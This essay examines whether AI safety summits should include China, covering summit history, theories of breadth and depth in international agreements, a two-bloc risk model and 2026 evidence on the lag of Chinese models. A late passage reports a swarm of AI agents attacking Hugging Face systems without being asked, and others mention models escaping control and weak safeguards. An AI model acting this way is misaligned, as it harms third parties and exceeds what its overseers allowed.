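# Breadth versus depth in AI safety forums: whether to include China

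## The AI summits and the dispute over inviting China

The AI summits are international meetings where governments discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence with companies, researchers and civil-society groups. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The fifth is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and Swissinfo reports that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

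The Bletchley meeting dealt mainly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the catastrophic risks they might pose. Harm could occur on a very large scale if people misuse a model (to design a pathogen, say) or if its developers lose control of it. Such harm would spread beyond the country where the model was built, which makes China, the leading AI power after the United States, relevant to these discussions. Governments have disagreed since 2023 about whether a forum on dangerous AI should include China. Some expect its presence to reduce any joint text to generalities, while others hold that an agreement on catastrophic risk means little without China.

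The AI summit series began without a charter or fixed membership. The host sets the agenda and guest list, so in 2023 the British government had to decide whether to invite China.

### How governments arrive at a declaration

The main joint product of a summit is usually a declaration, a political text that governments endorse together. Roughly, the host drafts it, other governments ask for changes, and the host redrafts it until enough of them are content. Much of this happens before any minister arrives. In 2023 formal engagement began in early September, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's two representatives, the technology expert Matt Clifford and the former diplomat Jonathan Black, opened talks with other countries and with AI companies, according to the UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Tech Monitor reported that British officials then toured the world seeking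 agreement to specific statements about AI risk. Single phrases mattered enough that, less than two weeks before the summit, Sunak was pressing other governments to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023).

Ministers use the word "sign" loosely when they say that governments sign a declaration. No parliament ratifies the text and no court can enforce it, so a government that ignores it breaks no law and risks some embarrassment at most.

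### Breadth, depth and coverage

People arguing about these texts tend to mix up three properties of an agreement. A noise problem in a block of flats can illustrate all three.

*Breadth* is how many governments take part in an agreement, and above all whether rival AI powers do. If eleven of the twelve households in an apartment block sign a set of house rules, the rules have breadth, and they have more if the eleven include two families who have not spoken for years.

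*Depth* is how far an agreement requires its parties to do something specific that they would not otherwise do. For example, an agreement among neighbors that "residents will be considerate" has almost no depth. A rule of "no drums after ten" has some, but only for a household that owns drums, since the others give up nothing by agreeing to it.

*Coverage* is the share of dangerous AI development that takes place under the parties to an agreement. If eleven of twelve households sign a noise agreement but the twelfth is home to a drummer, the agreement covers very little of the noise. A pact between the United States and China alone would have only two parties but would cover a large share of the world's frontier development.

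### The 2023 invitation

Sunak announced the summit in June 2023. The government at first spoke of inviting only "like-minded" countries, and its partners were uneasy when it began to consider China. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cited a report in the Japanese paper Nikkei that London and Tokyo disagreed about inviting China. Air Street Press cited later reports that the European Union and the United States also objected. Beijing wanted to participate fully, and the title of China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) states the official complaint.

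The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, had meanwhile held a small expert workshop on the summit's aims, without government involvement. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish*, by Garfinkel and Heim, reports that several participants thought the summit might be the only chance to bring China into productive talks on AI governance. They reasoned that the G7 and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, would leave China out by default, and that the United Nations might be too slow. China was still forming its own AI policy, and they thought it was more likely to adopt a framework that it could regard as partly its own work, so an invitation to a later summit, after others had written the principles, would be less useful. They also thought export controls on advanced chips would at most delay China's ability to build high-risk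 models.

One participant disagreed, arguing that China's presence could make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim list the possible drawbacks: other states and organisations might lose enthusiasm, disagreement might grow, and people might avoid some subjects with Chinese officials in the room. They add that side meetings among fewer governments would remove part of the problem. Several participants took the opposite view from the dissenter, but the workshop was small and Garfinkel and Heim do not claim that it reached a consensus. The dissenter's argument has lasted best, since it concerns what a meeting can produce and does not depend on opinions of the Chinese government.

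Air Street Press published the fullest case for exclusion. It belongs to a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and the essay is an investor's view. It gives three reasons:

1. China regulates AI chiefly for political control. Its rules on generative AI, for instance, require content to reflect "Socialist Core Values", so a shared vocabulary of safety would conceal different aims.
2. China has a record of bending international bodies to its purposes. Air Street Press cites market-opening commitments that China made on joining the World Trade Organisation in 2001 and, on its account, still violates, and a long campaign to move internet standards into the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency where only states can negotiate.
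3. Global governance of AI is out of reach for now, because the democracies have not agreed among themselves whether they want to prevent catastrophe, spread access or set standards for fair use. They should settle that first.

These reasons differ in strength. Air Street Press concedes that many of China's efforts in standards bodies failed once democracies organised against them, so the record partly shows China failing to get its way. The third reason has little to do with China, because if the democracies could not agree on what to govern, a text they wrote alone might also have been vague.

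The government decided in September to invite China. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, had just visited Beijing, and VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* reports his statement that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI while excluding one of the leading nations in the technology. The timing was awkward because the public had recently learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. One MP asked what assessment the science department had made of the invitation's effect on national security. The reply, in UK Parliament's *China* (2023), repeated Cleverly's reasoning almost word for word and described no assessment.

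Sunak defended the decision himself on 26 October, in a speech at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded, but said that inviting it was right even if it was not easy. His proposals asked little of the guests. He said governments could not work together until they had a shared understanding of the risks, which they lacked, so he sought a first international statement on the nature of those risks and an expert panel modelled on the UN's climate science body. Most of the value of a shared description of a danger comes from how many countries agree to it. The speech did not address the harder question of whether the same reasoning holds for a text with specific obligations.

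Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, published a letter on the same day asking him to withdraw the invitation. City A.M.'s *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes the letter. She wrote that the Chinese state had used technology to oppress millions of people and that it saw AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security. She argued that the 2020 decision to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks should have guided the decision on the invitation. She also wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed at this kind of ...".

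Her party was divided over the invitation. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said that the government's stance on China "smells of appeasement" and that engagement made Britain look weak. But Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who also wanted a tougher policy towards Beijing, said the invitation was broadly good news (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). He saw a risk that China would watch what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but preferred taking that risk to shutting China out before discussions had begun.

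Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, answered the worry about secrets more directly. He told City A.M. (*UK minister*) that the world could not have one Chinese method of making AI safe and another for everyone else, because that would not be safe. He said the summit would discuss safety, while Britain would keep its technical innovations for its allies. Separating the two is easy at a meeting of ministers but harder in technical work, where a good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon may also reveal something about how to get that help from it.

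Outside government, Alex Petropoulos's *Without China onside, Sunak's global AI safety summit will be pointless* put the argument from coverage most bluntly. It reasoned that dangerous models can easily be copied across borders, so everyone is only as safe as the least cautious developer allows. *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, was less emphatic. It observed that the invitation seemed to contradict Britain's own description of China as an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge", but found reasons for it in China's AI capabilities, its detailed regulations, and a 2023 British policy paper that left room for constructive relations. It added that Chinese participation would give the meeting more weight when several G7 leaders were staying away. That would help Britain's standing as host, but it has no bearing on whether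 the resulting text makes anyone safer. Chatham House recommended a long-term approach, with caution about the risks.

China had accepted Britain's invitation, but its attendance stayed in doubt until shortly before the summit. The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China in mid-October, and a day later Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed barriers and "unilateral coercive measures". LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023) reports that the prime minister could not promise that Chinese officials would come.

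Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session, and China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration along with the United States. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) noted that China did not back a separate agreement on testing AI models that Britain announced the next day. Some people had said that Britain should not invite China, and others that it would never get an agreement with China. "Both were wrong", Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. China's endorsement does refute the people who thought agreement was impossible. It doesn't show that Truss was wrong, because her prediction was about what China would do after agreeing, and it doesn't show how much the governments gave up to get the agreement.

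### Three objections that critics ran together

The critics of 2023 moved freely between three complaints, and each calls for different evidence.

Some critics complain that **China will water down the text** during negotiations. If every government must accept the wording, a reluctant one can hold out for vaguer language or bring in its own concerns. Wu's speech shows the kind of thing these critics had in mind. He defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had the right to develop the technology. *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) quotes an analyst who took this as an allusion to the American chip controls. The speech was not part of a declaration, however, so testing the complaint requires comparing what governments wrote with China and without it.

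Truss's main practical objection was that **China will not keep its word**, and the trade commitments that Air Street Press cites bear on the same objection. It concerns conduct after the summit, so any remedy would lie in checking compliance, and it does not settle whether to invite China. In *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, Connor Horsfall thought Truss may well have been right about compliance but still commended the government for inviting China. The objection is also weaker when the text is vaguer, because a declaration with no specific duties contains little that a country could break.

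Seely voiced a mild form of the fear that **China will gain sensitive knowledge**. A host can address much of this fear by keeping technical exchanges to closed sessions among allies, and governments can negotiate a declaration without showing one another how their models work.

The complaints affect one another. A government that never intends to comply has less reason to fight over wording, so a critic who expects China both to dilute the text and to ignore it needs to explain why it would do both. Perhaps Beijing dislikes being reminded of broken promises, or cares about precedent. And if delegates speak less freely for fear of leaks, as Garfinkel and Heim suggested they might, the text may end up less substantive even if no Chinese official asks for a change.

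This section focuses mainly on the first complaint, that China's presence makes agreements shallower. That complaint bears most directly on whom to invite, and it can be at least partly checked against the published declarations.

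## How admitting a rival can weaken an agreement

How governments reach decisions determines whether one reluctant government can make a whole text shallower. Unlike a parliament, an international meeting can't outvote a sovereign state and then bind it to the result, so negotiators usually work by consensus. Under consensus, a text goes ahead once no participant objects strongly enough to block it.

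Under that rule, each government compares the host's draft with the most it is prepared to accept, and the one with the lowest limit objects first. If the host wants that government's signature, it softens the passage until the objections stop. The most willing participants' limits don't affect the result, because the redrafting never comes near them.

In 1980 the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal stated the "law of the least ambitious programme", which Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, summarise as the claim that the least enthusiastic party tends to restrict international collaboration. They add that some authors equate it with two other ideas, the veto player and the joint decision trap, both of which hold that decision-making in international organisations leans strongly towards the status quo. "Law" is perhaps too strong a word, because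 the result follows only if every party must agree, all accept the same terms, and nobody can pay the reluctant party to go further. Negotiators try to get round each of these conditions.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical negotiation, five governments are drafting an agreement on testing AI models. Its depth can range from 0 (nobody has to do anything new) to 10 (foreign inspectors may stop a training run). Government A would accept a depth of up to 8, B up to 7, C and D up to 6, and E up to 3. Without E, the other four settle at 6, the most C and D will accept. If they admit E and insist on its signature, all five settle at 3.

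This loss comes from E's lower limit, not from the number of governments. Adding twenty participants with limits of 6 or above would leave the four-party text at 6, and if D's limit had already been 3, admitting E would not have weakened the text. Anyone who blames a rival for a vague text therefore has to show that the rival was the least willing party, which is not obvious when dozens of governments take part. The other four can also offer to publish their text at 6 without E, so E's objection only works if they would rather have its signature than the three points of depth.

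Drafters have several ways to get E's signature without writing a plain 3, such as using a vague verb. If they change "will test" to "will work towards testing", A can treat the text as a 6 at home while E treats it as a 2. All five sign, but the text looks deeper than it is, because a government can comply by meeting the least demanding reasonable reading. The phrase "as appropriate" has a similar effect, because it lets each government judge for itself whether the duty applies. A, B, C and D can use that discretion as well as E, so a strong-sounding text that contains the phrase can require less of everyone than a plain 3 would.

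A clause about national circumstances can work the same way, but it doesn't have to. If the negotiators write down what the circumstances change (for example, E tests only its largest models while the others test all of theirs), four governments keep their 6 and E accepts a 3. The five obligations then add up to 27, compared with 24 for the four alone and 15 for a common text at 3. This sum gives a step by E the same weight as a step by A, which is wrong if most of the dangerous development takes place in E. The argument from coverage starts from that point.

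The others can also offer E money, technical help or a concession on another subject. E might then raise its limit from 3 to 5, which would raise the common text to 5 as well. But the prospect of such an offer gives E a reason to understate its limit at the start. Between the United States and China, the obvious things to offer would be advanced chips and technical knowledge, which Washington restricts for other reasons. It is easier to give E a passage on a concern of its own, such as access to AI for poorer countries, but this makes the text longer and no deeper.

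### Good compliance with shallow promises

Dilution is hard to detect from compliance, because a diluted agreement is easy to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, against what they call the managerial school. Scholars of that school had found that states generally comply with their treaties despite little enforcement, and had concluded that violations call for help and clarification more than punishment. Downs and colleagues accept the finding but doubt the conclusion.

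Downs and colleagues use a story about school orchestras to explain their doubt about compliance rates. To find out whether cutting rehearsals does any harm, a school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra that rehearses less may have chosen easier music. Governments also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore think a compliance rate means little unless one knows how deep the treaty is.

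In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A cut of 5 percent is stable if the injured state would retaliate for two periods, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the general result is that deeper agreements need heavier punishment, so governments unwilling to punish will tend to write shallow ones.

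Several of the cases Downs and colleagues discuss fit this pattern. SALT II, the American-Soviet arms treaty of 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Mediterranean Plan, an anti-pollution agreement, is closer to the worked example. According to Downs and colleagues, its negotiators reached consensus by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution kept increasing. They admit that later arms treaties look like exceptions. The INF treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles and START cut strategic warheads by 40 percent, though neither had provisions for enforcement. They reply that the depth of these treaties is hard to judge because the comparison is with a Soviet system that no longer exists. This reply is least convincing for the INF treaty, which the two countries signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up.

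Near its end, the article suggests that members could restrict a regime to states that will seldom need to break its rules. The gain in depth among members might outweigh the loss from excluding others. The article leaves open whether the trade-off between depth and wide membership is real: "We do not know."

Two years later, in 1998, the same three scholars claimed more confidently that large agreements tend to end up deeper if they start small, as quoted in Gilligan (2004), *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* On this view, the willing states should set the terms and admit others once those others have moved closer to them. A later model, in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, also allows a small initial coalition to grow large over time. It describes a choice between narrow, deep, long-lasting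 agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones.

### When members can take on different obligations

The 1998 argument rests on a model that Gilligan retells in simplified form. Eleven states are numbered from least to most by how much pollution they want to put into a shared sea, and the members of the agreement vote on one level for all of them. If all eleven states join, they choose the level preferred by the middle state, state 6. If only the five cleanest join, they choose the much lower level preferred by state 3, so excluding the other six makes the agreement deeper.

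Gilligan argues that the trade-off between breadth and depth arises only if all members must adopt identical policies. Suppose two states want to clean up a shared sea and would agree on low pollution limits between themselves, while a third state is less willing. Admitting the third need not raise the limits for the other two, because it gains nothing from their pollution and only wants to continue its own. The three can sign a treaty that sets strict limits for the first two and a looser limit for the third, still below what it emits now, and all three are better off.

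He supports this with a bargaining model. Each state *i* chooses an emission level x_i and has a level z_i that it would choose if left alone. It would like everyone else to emit nothing. Its welfare is

U_i = −(x_i − z_i)² − Σ x_j²,

where the sum runs over all the other states. It loses by cutting its own emissions and it loses by suffering those of others. A state drawn at random proposes a treaty that lists the members and sets a separate limit for each. If any invited state refuses, no treaty takes effect in that round and the bargaining starts again. Once they have agreed, the members punish a cheat by returning to their old emissions for a time.

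In Gilligan's numerical example, four willing states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth, reluctant state would emit 2, for a total of 6. The table compares a treaty among the first four states with one that includes all five.

| Emissions | No treaty | Four-state treaty | Five-state treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposing state | 1 | 0.465 | 0.514 |
| Each of the other three willing states | 1 | 0.333 | 0.11 |
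| The reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.465 | about 2.18 |

The reluctant state cuts its emissions by only a third, but three of the willing states cut theirs further than they would have without it. The opposite happened when E joined the talks on AI testing, where each government had a fixed limit. In Gilligan's model, what a state will accept depends on what it gets in return, and a cut by the largest polluter is worth so much to the others that the proposer can demand more of them before they refuse. An AI power might similarly accept a strict rule if its main rival accepted even a weak one, and reject the same rule if the rival stayed outside. But the rival's presence could also make the others more guarded and lead them to accept less, as some of the possible drawbacks listed by Garfinkel and Heim would suggest.

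The model has a serious limitation, which Gilligan admits. In the example, the reluctant state would be better off outside the treaty, benefiting from the other four's cuts. It signs only because, under the model's rules, a single refusal leaves everyone without a treaty for the time being. Real states can usually decline and let the others go ahead. The model therefore shows that admitting a reluctant state need not make an agreement shallower, but it leaves out much of the difficulty of getting that state to join.

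Separate obligations do not suit every problem. Sometimes the purpose of an agreement is to create a common rule, as with a shared currency. Gilligan notes that when Europeans planned their monetary union, they discussed letting a "hard core" of countries go first. A single international threshold above which an AI model counts as too dangerous to release would be a similar case, since governments could not each set their own. Separate terms also take more work to negotiate. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, by Thompson and Verdier, describes a trade-off between this extra work and the waste in a uniform agreement, which offers every state the same incentives whatever its compliance costs.

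Gilligan's historical cases are less decisive than his algebra. The founders of the GATT, the 1947 trade agreement, invited countries widely and admitted some of the most protectionist in the world, and he finds no sign that anyone worried about losing depth. But a country can deny lower tariffs to outsiders, which it cannot do with cleaner air, and he did not model agreements whose benefits can be withheld. He also cites the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which came into force with 29 states and the European Community as members, accounting for 82 percent of world consumption of the main chemicals. Downs and colleagues cite the same protocol as a shallow agreement, because other researchers had concluded that it largely wrote down cuts that polluters were ready to make anyway. If those researchers are right, the protocol is poor evidence that an agreement can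 be both broad and deep.

### Whether shallow texts attract more members

Downs and colleagues observe that regimes with many members tend to cooperate only shallowly. This may be because the least willing members held out for softer wording. Or the text may have been shallow from the start, and many governments joined because it required nothing of them. A list of finished agreements and their signatories would look the same in both cases. But leaving a country out deepens the agreement only if that country's participation would have made it shallow.

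Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested how a treaty's content affects how many countries join it. They studied 211 global environmental treaties and protocols that were open to every country. By 2006, between 1 and 180 countries had ratified each one. They recorded whether each text contained certain features, such as numerical targets or a procedure for settling disputes, and used a statistical model for counts to estimate how each feature affected the number of ratifications. The model controlled for the other features, the treaty's subject and the number of years it had been open.

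| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Dispute settlement | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| A secretariat of its own | −34% |

Specific targets kept some countries from joining, as the usual view predicts, but monitoring and enforcement did not, and assistance seems to have attracted a great many. By 2006, for example, 170 countries had ratified the UN climate convention, which set no specific targets, and 109 had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which did. Kyoto had also been open for fewer years. But the Montreal Protocol combined targets, monitoring and enforcement with assistance for developing countries, and 164 countries ratified it. Bernauer and colleagues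 conclude that policymakers do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to gain members.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The finding on enforcement may mean only that the enforcement clauses in environmental treaties are too weak to deter anyone, which Bernauer and colleagues say they cannot rule out. The figure of 648 percent, or roughly seven and a half times as many ratifications, is probably due in part to selection, since negotiators are most likely to offer assistance when a problem requires poor countries to take part. The study also counts every country equally, so a rule that attracted forty small states but lost the one with the largest laboratories would count as a success. The main results held in separate analyses of rich, populous, democratic and autocratic states, but that does not show how any single great power behaves.

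The study's largest gap, for the question of inviting China, is that it examines treaties only after negotiations have finished. If negotiators had already removed every demanding target to keep a reluctant country on board, the treaty would enter the data as a shallow one with many members, and would appear to support the view that shallow texts attract signatures. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that such bargaining would probably lead them to underestimate how strongly specific obligations deter countries, and they found no satisfactory way to correct for this bias. They also acknowledge that a dilemma may well exist while governments are still setting the agenda and negotiating.

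Trade agreements offer a hint about that earlier stage. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that states face a trade-off between breadth and depth when they conclude their initial agreement, because preferences in a large group differ more at that point. They expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. If AI resembles trade in this way, the first AI texts were the most vulnerable to dilution.

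### When the text is not binding

Most of this theory concerns treaties, and a summit declaration does not meet all of its assumptions. For example, a single government has a weaker veto, because the host can publish the declaration with the names of whichever governments endorse it. How much the text is diluted then depends on how badly the host wants a particular government's signature. A host that wants it very badly may soften the draft before that government asks for anything.

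A government can also sign a text it does not intend to carry out. In the worked example, each government's limit reflected what it was prepared to do. With no ratification and no penalty, E could sign a text at 6 while intending to stop at 3. Admitting E would then leave the wording unchanged, but E would not do what it had promised. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a conference paper on the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organisation, distinguishes *de jure* depth, which is what members have agreed to do, from *de facto* depth, which researchers can estimate from how members behave. Comparing declarations can reveal only a loss of *de jure* depth.

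Gilligan's way around the trade-off, which is to let members adopt different policies, is also mostly unavailable, because all signatories to a declaration normally endorse the same text. Governments could attach individual pledges, but without them the assumption of identical policies fits the wording of a declaration better than it fits many treaties. We should therefore expect a trade-off in the wording, though not necessarily in conduct, since governments can behave very differently under the same vague sentence. The reassuring results of Bernauer and colleagues apply least of all, because they concern ratification, a stage that declarations do not have, and leave out the drafting, which determines how deep a summit text is.

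An agreement can also be shallow because nobody punishes violations, even if no rival is a member. In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, two states that never retaliate cannot sustain any tariff cut, because each does better by cheating. Nobody retaliates against a government for ignoring a summit declaration. So when AI safety requires a government to give up an advantage that others could seize, the model predicts a shallow declaration even among allies.

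## Why an agreement without the second AI power may achieve little

A deep agreement requires much of its members, but a catastrophe could start with a developer outside it. Singer (2026), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether a company builds it in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Singer thinks that neither the American nor the Chinese government can contain such misuse alone. Three staff members of Concordia AI, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety, made a similar case in The Diplomat early in 2024. Their article, *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China*, also covers models that escape human control.

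Competition makes the problem worse. If only one side slows its developers, the other may catch up, and it may cut its testing short to do so. Each side can foresee this and may refuse any restraint that its rival has not accepted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would prefer mutual restraint to a race, but whatever one side does, the other does better by racing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the idea to American companies, each of which risks falling behind if it slows down alone. The same reasoning is common in Washington. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and said that "every month counts".

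If governments do reason this way, leaving China out could cost depth as well as coverage, as Gilligan's bargaining model suggested.

### A model with two blocs

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depth a wider agreement can give up and still be worth having. Suppose that blocs A and B each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that the two chances are independent. The probability that neither bloc causes one is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the chance that at least one does is 19 percent.

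| Case | Risk in A | Risk in B | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10% | 10% | 19.0% |
| Deep agreement in A only | 4% | 10% | 13.6% |
| Shallow agreement in both | 7% | 7% | 13.5% |
| Shallower agreement in both | 8% | 8% | 15.4% |
| Deep agreement in A, and B speeds up | 4% | 12% | 15.5% |
| Deep agreement in A, and B slows too | 4% | 8% | 11.7% |

The deep but narrow agreement removes six percentage points of risk from A. Halving the depth to bring in B, so that the agreement removes three points from each bloc, reduces the total risk by about as much. But if admitting B weakens the agreement until it removes only two points from each, the narrow agreement is better. Even if the narrow agreement cut A's risk to zero, however, B's 10 percent would remain.

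In the fifth case, A's restraint encourages B to hurry, which raises B's risk to 12 percent. The narrow agreement then no longer beats even the weaker of the two broad ones, though it is still better than no agreement. A's restraint would leave the world worse off than before only if B's risk rose above about 15.6 percent. The coverage argument is therefore a reason to expect less from an agreement without China, but such an agreement would be pointless only if the rival reacted much more strongly.

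The result depends heavily on the assumption that the blocs start out equally dangerous. When most of the danger lies in one bloc, a deep agreement in that bloc reduces the joint risk more than a shallow agreement in both. If A begins at 16 percent and B at 4, for example, the joint risk is almost the same as before (19.4 percent). With the same proportional cuts, the deep agreement in A alone lowers it to 10.1 percent, while the shallow agreement in both lowers it only to 13.7 percent.

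The model also leaves out any link between the two blocs' risks, which are probably not independent. Developers copy one another's methods and could copy the same flaw, while a frightening accident in one bloc might make the other more careful. The model treats every catastrophe as equally bad. It omits the possibility that an authoritarian government might use a lead in AI to dominate others, which many American officials see as one of the main dangers. It covers a single period, so a shallow agreement cannot grow deeper, and it assumes that both blocs comply with what they have signed.

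### How close Chinese developers are

Each bloc's share of the danger depends partly on how capable its models are. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a comparison of the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and most of the best Chinese models are open-weight. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for the closed American model that performed about as well and compared their release dates.

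AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse in the network attack. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also made little effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may slightly understate what they can do.

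AISI warns that these results do not support conclusions about other capabilities. They also do not show whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April.

Soon afterwards the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, from the company Moonshot. They released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The other was the simulated network attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives these results:

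| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on ExploitBench | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the system, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the American models, but it completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which remain on in the public versions. Comparing raw ability therefore understates the Chinese model's share of the practical danger of misuse.

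Later estimates cover more than hacking and give a similar lag. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts it at six and a half months across dozens of tests, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the research group Epoch AI had found a lag of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The article added that the lag might grow to nine months because the US government had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and American companies had strengthened their defences against *distillation* (training one model on the outputs of another).

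Chinese state media describe the gap differently. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that it had shrunk to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a lead of several months may amount to only a few points on a test where every good model scores near the maximum. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), an article from Bloomberg Businessweek, describes such a test, in which seven Chinese and American models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop and most of the sites worked perfectly. Harder tests are more informative about catastrophic risk, because few people consider the ability to build a simple website dangerous.

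The effect of a lag of about half a year on the coverage argument depends on the danger. If the worry is that criminals will use a model to attack hospitals, an agreement among American developers would protect the hospitals only until an open Chinese model reached the same level, and after that nobody could recall the copies. AISI describes the interval as time for defenders to prepare. An agreement among only the leading companies covers most of the danger that developers will lose control of the newest and strongest systems, for as long as those companies keep their lead.

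### The appeals of 2026

The argument became more urgent in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including the leading American ones, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi strongly supports this request and points out that it is about preparing for future coordination, not slowing down now. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the regulatory climate. The signatories did not need Chinese officials to agree to the wording, so including China is evidently not the only reason for cautious language.

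Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that AI was now helping to build its successors, and that this could outrun people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed by a recent attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents targeted systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

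His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

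Amodei adds that the steps need not happen strictly in this order, but only the last one involves China, and it comes with conditions. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China and stop unauthorised distillation. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him as wanting the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), repeats that Washington should seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

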